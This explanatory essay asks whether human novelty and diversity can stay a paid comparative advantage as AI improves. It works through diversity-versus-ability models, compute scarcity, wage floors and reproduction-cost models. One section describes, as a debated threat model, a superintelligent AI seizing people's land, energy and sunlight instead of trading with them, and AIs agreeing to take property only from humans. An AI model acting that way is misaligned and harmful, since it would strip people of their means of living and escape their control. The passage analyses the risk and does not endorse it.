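# Can Human Novelty Remain an Economic Comparative Advantage Beside Advanced AI?

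## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

As AI systems take over more paid work, economists, psychologists and commentators have looked for kinds of work in which people will stay useful. One candidate is producing novel ideas. In the strongest version of the argument, an AI model may write a better story or propose a better experiment than most individuals can, but a thousand people will try more kinds of idea than a thousand requests to the leading models will produce. This is because people speak different languages, have lived different lives and want different things, while the leading models are few and learned from much the same data. Some of the odd ideas will be the best ones, or will contribute to later ones. If so, buyers have a reason to keep paying people even where AI does the average job better.

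*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) tests the idea on writers of metaphors and sets it out as a causal chain. Diverse contributors produce a varied pool of ideas, and that pool supplies raw material for the new combinations behind innovation. The first link fails if very different people hand in similar work, perhaps because they all consulted the same chatbot. The second fails if variety doesn't make the pool more valuable. The chain also ends at innovation, so a further step is needed to connect it to anyone's wages.

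### Who argues it, and in which version

The version above is about wider exploration. An essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review attributes it to a trait of character, the open-ended curiosity that leads people to venture into the unknown. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) gives a more statistical reason. Even when many individuals hold wrong theories, their errors tend to scatter, and in some settings pooling their predictions partly cancels those errors.

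Another version of the claim is that people know better than AI what other people will like. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, cite the fiction writer Ted Chiang for this view about taste, and the economists David Autor and, in joint work, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb for the related view that AI will continue to need human direction. Taste is different from exploration, since a person with excellent taste may add nothing to the range of what exists. Programmable Mutter's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, a reply to Chiang, makes a similar distinction about AI, which might produce real art and still leave the arts as a whole less varied.

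Some economists and psychologists argue instead that buyers will pay for human origin, the fact that a person made something, regardless of its quality. The economist Alex Imas calls the goods and services to which this applies the relational sector. Conlon and Schwardmann tested the taste and human-origin versions of the claim in an experimental market for computer games and found support for neither.

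In the last version of the claim, the customers are AI developers. Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models can lose rare content, a failure known as model collapse. Developers might therefore have to keep buying new human work as training data, and writers could sell to them even if readers always chose AI writing.

Critics dispute the premise that people are more varied than AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that modern scientists attend similar schools and read similar textbooks and journals, and that AI can search where human intuition does not lead. It adds that somebody has to design AI systems for variety, because models absorb human fashions and omissions along with human knowledge. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) accepts that people have an advantage where nobody knows the possible outcomes, let alone their odds, but calls that advantage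 "strictly provisional".

### The economic terms

An *absolute advantage* is the ability to make more of something than another producer with the same time or resources. The *opportunity cost* of a good is what its producer gives up making to produce one unit of it. A producer has a *comparative advantage* in a good if its opportunity cost for that good is lower than the other producer's. It can have this advantage even if it is worse at making everything. *Full automation* means that AI and robots can do every task people are paid to do, whether or not anyone uses them for every task. *Compute* means the chips, energy and running time that AI systems use, treated as a scarce resource with a price.

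David Ricardo formalised the difference between absolute and comparative advantage in 1817. An Econlib article on AI argues that much of the panic about jobs comes from listing absolute advantages, such as how fast a language model summarises a report, even though specialisation depends on opportunity costs.

Writers on creativity often use "comparative advantage" more loosely, to mean whatever people are relatively good at. For example, *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* looks for the comparative advantages of human and artificial minds by comparing how well they predict results and how their explanations differ. This comparison of abilities can show that people bring something different to science, but it leaves out opportunity cost, so it cannot by itself show who should specialise in what, or for what pay.

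The phrase "people will still have a role" also often blurs three outcomes, which are that people have some work, that they earn a good wage from it, and that they receive a large share of all income. Suppose that total income in an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while workers' income grows from 60 to 90, with the same number of workers. Everyone still has a job and pay has risen by half, yet the workers' share has dropped from 60% to 9%. An economy could also offer everyone work at a wage that does not cover food and rent. The economist Tyler Cowen says that comparative advantage will leave many jobs for people, with more leisure, which is a forecast about the first outcome. Somebody could agree with him and still expect workers to earn low wages or receive a small share of income.

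### A novel work and a varied pool

*Novelty* is how far a single idea or work departs from what already exists, judged together with how good it is. *Collective diversity* is how much the ideas or works in a pool differ from one another.

An editor has two piles of ten stories. In the first, every story is well made and readers rate each one 7 out of 10, but all ten are about a lighthouse keeper who finds an old letter. The second has a ghost story, a courtroom farce, a diary in verse and seven others unlike these, with scores of 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first pile has the better average, 7 against 5.3. A reader who will get one story at random should prefer the first pile, and may well find the lighthouse story original because they haven't seen the other nine. An editor who can read everything but print only the best story should prefer the second pile, because it contains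 a 9. An editor filling an anthology should also prefer the second, because its stories are varied.

The second pile's advantage, though, depends on someone reading all ten stories to find the 9, which takes work. Its top score also has to be higher than the first pile's. If its scores had run from 1 to 6, the pile would have been just as varied, but the editor with one slot would have had no use for it.

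### Exploration and exploitation

In a 1991 paper on learning in organisations, the organisation theorist James March gave the classic account of why a group needs variety. He distinguished exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the better use of what one already knows. Exploitation produces results sooner and more reliably, so organisations tend to favour it and can end up very good at an inferior method.

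March illustrated this with a simulation. The members of an organisation hold beliefs about the world, some right and some wrong. A shared code, which represents the organisation's rules and customs, is updated from the beliefs of members whose knowledge is more accurate than the code, and members in turn adopt beliefs from the code. If they do so quickly, everyone soon agrees and the code stops improving. Slow learners keep their unusual beliefs for longer, which leaves time for the correct ones to enter the code, so the group ends up knowing more. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) examines the same trade-off in groups where people and AI agents search together.

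### Can a varied group beat an able one?

March's model explains why a group should not agree too soon, but it does not compare varied people with more capable ones, and the argument depends on that comparison. The best-known attempt to make it is by Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

Their main evidence is a simulation with 2,000 points on a circle, each assigned a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with the list 1, 4, 11 checks the point one step ahead and moves there if its value is higher. It then checks four ahead, then eleven, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped, and they keep taking turns until none of them can improve.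 A group can therefore get stuck only at a point where every member is stuck.

Hong and Page ranked all the possible solvers by how well they did alone and compared the ten best with ten picked at random. Averaged over 50 trials, the best ten reached 92.56 and the random ten 94.53. The best ten did worse because solvers who do well on a given circle tend to use the same few step lengths. They get stuck in the same places, so a second one adds little to the first. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise with groups of nine. On one circle, all of the top nine solvers used the steps 4 and 12. The random group won in 97.6% of the 1,000 runs.

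In a run that Hong and Page report in full, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so the random group gave up very little ability to get its variety. This matters a good deal for the comparison with AI, because the simulation did not test a group whose members are far worse than the alternative.

Hong and Page added a theorem. It assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that for every solution short of the best, some solver can improve on it, and that there is a single best solver. Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn group beats an equally large group of the best individuals from a larger draw.

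The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem is false as printed and trivial once corrected. It fails when two solutions have the same value, because a solver can then move without improving anything. With ties ruled out, her reconstruction of the proof can be illustrated with a die whose faces stand for six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six, who together always find the best solution. The best 50 of 10,000 throws will almost certainly be copies of the same top solver, and by assumption they do no better than one copy. The theorem thus compares all six solvers with the top solver alone. Thompson concluded that it has no bearing on hiring, because employers don't choose from a pool of clones.

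She also rejected the simulation, arguing that its result came from randomness rather than diversity. When she built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random group.

Kuehn's reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though it finds value in her point about randomisation. Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) disputes that point as well. Grim and colleagues trace the problem to Hong and Page's measure, which compares two lists position by position, so 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different although they contain the same three steps. When Grim and colleagues built groups without randomness to cover as many different step lengths as possible, those groups clearly beat the random ones. Thompson's critics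 are therefore more convincing on the simulation, where the groups' success comes from their range of step lengths. Her account of the theorem holds up better, and Grim and colleagues themselves rest the case on the simulation.

Grim and colleagues also found conditions under which the result fails. On Hong and Page's circle, neighbouring points have unrelated values, so skill on one problem doesn't predict skill on the next, and the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. Grim and colleagues smoothed the circle so that nearby points had similar values, as nearby solutions to many real problems do. Once the smoothing passed a modest level, ability began to carry over between problems, and the best individuals won by a small margin. Varied groups won again when the solvers had more step lengths to draw on.

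Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, works out an exact rate of exchange for a different task, voting on which option is correct. Each voter favours the right option over any wrong one by an average margin *d*, but with probability *p* ignores private judgement and copies an opinion leader. Less copying means more diversity. In the worst case, where the leader backs only wrong options, cutting *p* by *e* is at least as good as raising *d* by *a* when

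*e* ≥ *a*(1 − *p*) / (1 + *d*).

With *d* at 0.4 and *p* at 0.1, a group that is 0.1 more competent loses its lead if the other group cuts its copying from 10% to about 3.6%. But copying cannot fall below zero, so in this example diversity can make up for a competence gap of at most about 0.16. Training data shared by several AI models would act much like an opinion leader, which favours the human side. But if AI's lead in competence is larger than the limit, human diversity cannot make up for it.

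The dispute continues. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists ten assumptions behind the theorem, including an unlimited supply of copies, and proves that ability beats diversity under assumptions he considers more realistic. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models do not reliably show when. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, thinks critics have been too quick to call the theorem irrelevant to real democracies.

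The clones are the least serious problem in applying the mathematical model to people and AI. Thompson herself remarked that algorithms, unlike people, can duplicate each other exactly, and a company can run 10,000 copies of its best AI model. Copies of a language model do vary somewhat, because it picks its words partly at random. Two other features matter more. Every solver in the mathematical model recognises a better solution immediately and without effort, so the model omits the editor's work of reading the pile. The mathematics also does not require the varied solvers to be human, so a sufficiently mixed collection of AI systems would have the same advantage.

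### The questions to test

The argument therefore needs evidence from outside the model. Its premises come down to eight questions:

1. If AI can do everything better, what does comparative advantage still guarantee to people?
2. What sets the pay for novelty once computers can reproduce it?
3. Do people, as a group, produce a wider range of ideas than AI models do?
4. Can developers make AI as varied as people?
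5. Does the extra variety lead to discoveries, or to work that buyers value more?
6. Must AI developers keep paying for new human work?
7. Do buyers pay more for a thing because a person made it?
8. Does human variety survive once people use AI themselves?

The exploration version requires people to have a wider range than AI, and requires that lead to be valuable, durable and hard for AI to copy. The human-origin version requires none of this if buyers care enough about who made the thing. The training-data version depends on what developers need and cannot get more cheaply elsewhere. The taste version requires people to pick or design what buyers prefer, which they could do without being varied. The question about pay applies to all four versions.

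## Working out what comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 reports or 10 original designs, while a person can make one report or half a design. The AI is better at both. But in the time it takes to make one design, the AI could have written 10 reports, while the person could have written only 2. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in designs.

If the person spends an hour on design instead of writing a report, the AI can skip half a design and use the three minutes saved to write five reports. The total number of designs stays the same, and there are four more reports overall because the person wrote one fewer. Comparative advantage guarantees a gain of this kind however fast the AI is, as long as its lead is larger in one task than in the other.

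### From output to wages

Who benefits from the four extra reports depends on prices. The economist Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, gives the rule that an employer follows. People get a task when

wage ÷ person's hourly output < price of an AI hour ÷ AI's hourly output.

If an AI hour costs $10, a design made by AI costs $1, so an hour of the person's design work is worth $0.50. Nobody would hire the person at a higher wage. A report made by AI costs $0.10. If the wage fell below that, employers would also want people to write reports, and competition for workers would push the wage back up. The wage therefore lies between $0.10 and $0.50. It is $0.50 if buyers want more designs than people can supply, because AI then makes the rest and a design sells for $1. It is $0.10 if there are so many people that some have to write reports.

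| Price of an AI hour | AI's cost per report | AI's cost per design | Range of the person's hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | $100 | $10 to $50 |
| $10 | $0.10 | $1 | $0.10 to $0.50 |
| $1 | $0.01 | $0.10 | $0.01 to $0.05 |

The person should specialise in designs in every row, but their pay varies a thousandfold between rows. Making the AI ten times faster at both tasks, while it still cost $10 an hour, would have the same effect on wages as cutting its price to $1 an hour. Eight hours of the person's work are worth at most 24 minutes of AI time, whatever that time costs.

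Low wages matter less if the things people buy also become cheap. At $0.05 an hour, a worker can still buy half a design with an hour's pay, because a design then costs $0.10. Trade never leaves the worker with fewer reports and designs than the worker could have made alone. But food and housing may not get cheaper when designs do, because they require land and energy. If a day's food and rent cost $20, eight hours' work at the top wage covers them only if an AI hour costs at least $50.

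In this example, the argument that people explore more widely than AI means that AI could not produce some designs at 10 an hour. If an AI needed an hour to match one of these designs, and an AI hour cost $10, the wage could be at most $5. If no AI could match it at any price, the cost of AI would not limit the wage. Pascual Restrepo's growth model, covered in the next section, applies a similar limit to a whole economy.

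### Noah Smith's case for scarce compute

The economics blogger Noah Smith made a widely discussed case for the top row of the table in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (March 2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. He borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from deals.

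The venture capitalist has limited hours. Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that AI is similarly limited by compute, which people don't need for their own work. In his example, using a certain amount of compute for a one-hour doctor's appointment could produce $1,000 of value, compared with $200 from a human doctor. But the same compute could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, so it should be used for that while the human sees the patient. When a reader objected that compute would become extremely cheap, Smith replied that cheap compute makes society richer, and a richer society bids up the price of AI's best uses.

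This works only if there is always another $2,000 engineering job for the next unit of compute. Suppose instead that there is enough compute for all those jobs and the price of a unit falls to $100. An AI appointment then costs $100 and is five times as valuable as the human one, so the human doctor can charge about $20. Smith himself cites a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages fall suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task only people could do.

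Smith also cautioned that if AI owners can turn energy and land into more AI, they may bid up prices until other people cannot afford fuel or food. He compared this to agribusiness taking most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households run short. In that case, a high price for AI time would not protect workers, because it would also raise the price of the energy and land that can produce AI time. In the worked example, AI owners would outbid the worker whenever the resources needed to support a person for a day could run the AI for more than 24 minutes.

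But if chip factories limit the supply of AI, extra energy can't produce more of it, and AI time can be expensive while food stays cheap. Smith thought this plausible because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years (Rock's Law), while energy prices have changed little. He also expected governments to step in before people starved. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain, and recommended some legal limit on data centres so that people keep the energy and land they need.

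### Steve Newman's objections

Steve Newman replied within days in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, on his blog Am I Stronger Yet? He pointed out that human work may be worse as well as slower. Patients would not want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. Most jobs also use up valuable inputs, and a worse worker gets less out of them.

Suppose that each design needs a $3 prototype, and that all of the AI's prototypes work but only two in three of the person's do. At $10 per AI hour, a working design from the AI costs $4 in total. A working design from the person costs $4.50 in prototypes alone, so nobody would take the person's designs even for free. The person would have to write reports for $0.10 an hour instead. At $1,000 per AI hour, the wasted prototypes would hardly matter.

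Newman also doubted that people could retrain quickly enough as the best use of their time changed. Smith had raised the same worry. If AI took over medicine for ten years and people were then needed again, the medical schools would have withered.

Newman and Smith then discussed the subject by email, and Newman published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why a planetary overlord interested only in wealth would feed and house people when the same land, materials and electricity could go into chip factories, solar panels and robots. Compute is limited at any moment, but investment raises the limit over time. Smith answered that comparative advantage does require some limit specific to AI, and that whether one lasts depends on technology. Newman added that the world could still build more chip factories even if they became more expensive, and Smith agreed.

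They ended up agreeing on most points. There will be plenty of work if nature limits how efficiently resources can be turned into AI, or if governments impose a limit. Otherwise, people could live on shared wealth, for instance from nationalised natural resources. If none of this happens, much of the population could become destitute, though Smith noted that this also requires AI to replace every human skill. Newman didn't expect a natural limit. Smith's final claim therefore depended on there being a limit, natural or imposed, and comparative advantage cannot show that there will be one.

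### Horses

Critics of the optimistic case often bring up horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet motor vehicles still replaced them. Smith explains that feed was getting cheaper, but that space for city stables and the time people spent looking after horses had become too valuable.

*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) argues that people are in a better position than horses were. Engines were about equally superior to horses at every job, which made the two nearly perfect substitutes, meaning that an engine replaced about the same number of horses in any task. AI's lead over people varies by task. People can also use new technology, whereas horses couldn't operate tractors. And people own the AI systems and will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make, while little of the income from mechanised farming was spent on services that horses could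 provide.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Why humans are probably not headed for the glue factory* also accepts that the comparison with horses would be straightforward if AI were a perfect substitute for human labour. The AI in the worked example is an imperfect substitute, because it replaces 100 people at reports but only 20 at designs. If it could make 50 designs an hour, it would replace 100 people at either task and the wage would be exactly $0.10. Imperfect substitution can therefore raise the person's pay from $0.10 to as much as $0.50, a large percentage increase but still very little money. Tabarrok grants that people could produce more alongside AI yet earn less, if the prices of what they make fall faster than their output rises.

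### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, writing in early 2025 for the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that comparative advantage is fully compatible with wages too low to buy enough food. Anyone willing to work for almost nothing can find a job, so he asks what the job would pay. His answer starts from a standard formula for an economy's output,

*Y* = *A* · *Lᵃ* · *Kᵇ*,

where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the output added by one more unit of labour, which is

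*a* · *A* · *Lᵃ⁻¹* · *Kᵇ*.

Because *a* is less than 1, more labour lowers the wage if nothing else changes. AI that can do every job amounts to a huge increase in labour. With *a* at 0.6, ten times as much labour cuts the wage by 60%. Capital can also grow. If it grows tenfold too, and *a* and *b* add up to 1, the wage returns to its old level. But some inputs, such as land, are fixed. If land accounts for 0.2 of the exponents, leaving 0.8 for labour and capital together, tenfold growth in both lowers the wage by 37%. Technology then has to improve by 58% to make up for it, and by another 58% for the next tenfold growth.

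When all workers are human, this process can push wages only so low, because people who can't afford food die and the resulting shortage of labour raises wages. AI workers would remove that limit. Barnett expects them eventually to be more productive than people while using no more energy, so the wage could settle at the cost of running an AI. He puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He stresses that even if wages fell that low, people might live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

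The main reply is that technology has outpaced this process for two centuries. Tabarrok points out that wages rose even as workers faced competition from a rapidly growing population, because technical progress and investment grew faster still. AI could speed up both. Barnett agrees that wages may rise for many years, even after AI that can do every job is widely used. His long-run argument is that progress must eventually end. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

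That is a good reason to expect growth to stop eventually, but a weak reason to expect it to stop by 2125. The risk within 20 years depends more on whether AI multiplies faster than the factories, railways and other capital that make workers productive. Barnett's odds are his own guesses, informed by these arguments rather than calculated from the model.

Hendrickson's more recent defence of comparative advantage also leaves the problem open. As AI improves, he argues, demand for compute rises and demand for labour falls, until people are cheap enough to keep some tasks. Firms also gain a reason to invent new tasks for cheap workers. So in his account, falling relative wages keep people employed, and he acknowledges that comparative advantage would be little comfort to people living at subsistence.

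### Three assumptions to check

Comparative advantage guarantees good pay only if AI cannot be copied without limit, hiring and supervising people costs little, and property rights hold.

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) works out what happens if there is more compute than worthwhile problems to use it on. Some compute sits idle, and the price of compute falls to zero. If the AI also needs no human help, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. Firms can prevent this by creating new problems, which means turning a messy need into a job that an AI can do and somebody can check and pay for. Suppose a solved problem is worth 1 and AI solves 90% of those it attempts. If setting up a new problem costs 0.3, firms keep creating them until compute is scarce again and its price reaches 0.6. If setup costs 0.9 or more, firms stop creating problems and compute stays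 free. Garicano concludes that AI will displace people from work, as machines displaced horses, only if it works autonomously, compute exceeds the available problems, and new problems are expensive to create.

His model takes the amount of compute as given. If firms can always add more at a known cost, the price of AI time can't stay far above that cost. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) assumes they can, and it describes an illustrative economy in which human variety keeps people employed. The economy has six coders who write badly, six writers who code badly and two coordinators. Mixed teams of them can outperform an AI that matches the average individual. When such an AI arrives and firms can run any number of copies for 1 unit each, all fourteen people keep their jobs. But coders' and writers' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90, and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, because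 the copies push down the price of what everyone produces. That lower price also means each unit of pay buys more. Once the AI beats every human at both coding and writing, pay is 0.39 for coders and writers and 0.48 for coordinators.

People accept such pay because not working is worth only 0.25 to them. In another run, Imas and colleagues raise that value to 1 and gradually make the AI copies better at working together. When AI firms become cheaper than human ones, all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once.

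The second assumption, about the cost of employing people, is easy to overlook. Newman remarked that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to a person. In the worked example, an hour of human design work saves three minutes of AI time. If an AI spends more than three minutes briefing the person and checking the result, the arrangement loses money at any wage. A higher price for AI time doesn't help, because it raises the cost of supervision along with the value of the time saved.

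Handing work back and forth between a person and AI can also cancel the person's advantage at a single step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who fetches data, analyses it and drafts a report. If AI does all three steps, someone has to check only the final report. If a person does the analysis, someone also has to check the data that the AI fetched. So a firm may leave the analysis to AI even where a person would do that step more cheaply. In records of business processes and in lists of tasks for each occupation, Demirer and colleagues found that AI tends to do consecutive steps and is more likely to do a given kind of step where it also does the neighbouring ones. This fits their explanation, although some workflows may suit AI better throughout.

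### What if the stronger party can take instead of trade?

The third assumption is that whoever controls the AI has to pay for what people own. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals would not have to. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he works through a two-country example of comparative advantage and accepts the arithmetic, but the arithmetic depends on both parties continuing to exist. He notes that when Europeans reached the Americas, the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

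He applies the same reasoning to sunlight. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up less than a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. But it would leave the gap only if it cared about people, or if they could offer it something worth more than the light. In the worked example, a day of human design work saves at most 24 minutes of AI time. If the land and energy that support a person could run the AI for an hour a day, anyone able to seize them would gain more by doing so than by trading.

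The economist Robin Hanson answered this kind of worry in 2009 on his blog Overcoming Bias. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they most need neighbours who respect their property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect people, people can live comfortably on their investments in a very rich economy. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that modest savings today could support many descendants if property stays secure.

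Hanson made a similar argument in *The Age of Em*, his book about a future economy of emulated human minds. He suggested that these minds might hesitate to rob ordinary humans if both relied on the same legal and financial systems. A critic on Econlib (2016) called that argument "much weaker than it looks". The argument works as long as AIs cannot take human property without putting their own at risk. AIs that could agree on a rule for taking property only from humans would not face that risk, though many AIs with conflicting interests might struggle to agree on one.

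Even if Hanson is right, only people who own assets would be protected. He does not expect people to have much to offer as workers by then, so anyone without savings or a share in the AI economy would still need support from others.

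## Estimating pay for novelty once computers can reproduce it

In the earlier example of reports and designs, the cost of an AI-made design limited what anyone would pay a person for one. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) builds a model of a whole economy around this limit. Its central quantity is the *reproduction cost* of a person's work, the compute needed to do what that person does in a given time.

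### The model

For each kind of work, the amount done is

work done = hours of human labour + (compute used ÷ reproduction cost per hour).

If it takes 10 units of compute to reproduce an hour of human design work, then 100 hours of human labour plus 500 units of compute produce as much design as 150 hours of human labour alone. Output depends on the amount of each kind of work, and doubling all of these amounts doubles output.

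Restrepo assumes full automation, which he calls artificial general intelligence. The compute needed to reproduce each kind of human work becomes finite and then settles at a final value, while the total supply of compute grows without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines use as compute. He treats work that seems to need a human touch, such as therapy, as reproducible with a large amount of compute. He doubts that anyone would keep a sick child away from a vastly better AI doctor because it wasn't human.

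The model divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, because otherwise its price would rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include energy production, logistics and science. *Supplementary* work can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. His examples of this kind include literature, arts and crafts, design, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

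### Why AI ends up doing all bottleneck work

In a simple example, an economy has two kinds of work, routine and original. Its output is the square root of the product of the two amounts, so both are bottlenecks. People have 100 hours to offer. Reproducing an hour of routine work takes 1 unit of compute, and reproducing an hour of original work takes 10, so people do the original work.

| Compute | Output | Hourly wage, in units of output | Labour's share of income |
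|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 316 | 1.58 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,739 | 1.58 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 15,970 | 1.58 | 1% |

At first, firms use all their compute for routine work. As compute grows, routine work becomes plentiful and original work becomes scarce by comparison, so the wage triples, while each extra unit of compute is worth less than the last. When compute reaches 1,000 units, an hour of original work is worth the same as the 10 units of compute that could replace it. Beyond that point, firms use compute for both kinds of work, and the wage stops rising.

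Restrepo argues that people can have a comparative advantage in original work even if AI does it too, because comparative advantage does not require full specialisation. Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods implies only that at least one country specialises. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. People, like the smaller country, still specialise in original work, but they are no longer its only source. If AI did only routine work, compute would be wasted because the supply of routine work would keep growing while the supply of original work stayed fixed.

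In the long run, the wage for bottleneck work is

wage = value of a unit of compute × reproduction cost per hour,

or 0.158 × 10 = 1.58 in the example. People who can do several kinds of work earn most by doing whichever would take the most compute to reproduce.

### A falling share and a higher average

Once the wage is fixed and output grows with compute, labour's share of income must approach zero. Restrepo illustrates the scale with estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all of today's computers. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 80,000 times the computing power of those computers. But he also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would make the human contribution negligible. Brain estimates are a rough guide at best, because a computer may need far less computation than a whole brain performs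 to do a particular job.

Total wages are still at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a small representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI, go back to the old methods and produce as much per head as before, which would be more than they earned outside. A competitive economy would already have made any change that raised output in this way.

The argument holds only if labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land, its workers have to outbid AI firms for it. Restrepo answers that combined income from wages and land would still rise, but this helps only workers who own land. His result also concerns the total, so people with some skills can lose while others gain.

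The starting point also matters, because Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute. In *Discussion*, a published response to the model, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. They note that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert part of a job. For a designer or a scientist, that part may well be originality.

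### Infinite, high and falling reproduction costs

Whether novelty pays in this model depends on what happens to its reproduction cost.

If no amount of compute can replace the person, the wage in the small economy would keep rising with compute, to 5 at 10,000 units and 15.8 at 100,000, and labour would keep half of all income. This outcome would support the exploration argument, but Restrepo's assumptions exclude it. The outcome also requires novelty to be a bottleneck. If novelty is supplementary, the economy can grow without it, and its price need not rise even if only people can supply it.

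If the cost of reproducing original work is high but finite, the wage rises for longer and then levels off. Raising that cost from 10 units to 1,000 lifts the final wage from 1.58 to 15.8. People could live very well on that, but their pay would stop growing while the economy kept growing.

If reproducing an hour of someone's original work takes $100 of compute, that person's wage can be at most $100 an hour, and this ceiling falls as the cost of reproduction falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of about six each year. If the same rate applied here and the price of compute stayed fixed, the ceiling would be about $17 after one year and $3 after two.

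This differs from Restrepo's model, in which reproduction costs eventually stop falling. He must be right that they stop, since ten years of decline at that rate would lower the ceiling to less than a thousandth of a cent. Nobody knows at what level they will stop, and the final wage in his model depends on that level.

The assumption that the price of compute is fixed matters more than it seems to. Suppose better algorithms let computers reproduce every kind of work with a sixth of the compute. Each unit of compute then produces six times as much, so it is worth six times as much in goods. By Restrepo's formula, the wage measured in goods doesn't change. In the small economy, the wage stays at 1.58 if the compute needed for both kinds of work falls sixfold, but drops to 0.65 if only the compute needed for original work does. The wage therefore depends on how fast the cost of reproducing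 original work falls compared with the cost of the other things people buy, such as housing.

### What the price data show

The sixfold figure also measures the compute for training a model, whereas the wage ceiling depends mainly on the cost of running one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected running costs from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. They attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

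| Yearly fall in the cost of matching the work | Ceiling now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold (training compute) | $100 | $17 | $3 |
| Threefold (running cost, algorithms only) | $100 | $33 | $11 |
| Five- to tenfold (running cost, all causes) | $100 | $10 to $20 | $1 to $4 |

The threefold estimate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. That interval would put the ceiling after one year between $15 and $65.

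Prices also fall at very different rates depending on the difficulty of the task, which averages don't show. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. Running the most capable models of the day, however, became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. So the first AI that can match a piece of original work may be expensive to run, but the price of matching that work may then fall quickly.

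The ceiling on pay is also likely to drop in steps. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the price of a given quality of AI output falls by 71% a year, but the posted prices of existing models hardly change. Nearly all of the fall comes from new models that offer more for the money. An illustrator's ceiling might therefore stay the same for months and then drop sharply on the day a new model is released.

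In Restrepo's account of the transition, wages adjust gradually when compute is the limiting factor, but make similar jumps when algorithms are. In the second case, people who are the only source of some bottleneck work earn a premium for their scarcity, then lose all of it at once when an algorithm can do the last of their tasks. High pay for originality today could therefore reflect either a lasting or a temporary advantage.

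None of these price studies measured original work. Their tests have answers that a computer can mark right or wrong. For a direct estimate, researchers would take a set of paid commissions completed by people and find the cheapest AI process whose results buyers valued as highly. They would have to include the cost of failed attempts and of choosing among the outputs, and repeat the exercise with each new generation of models.

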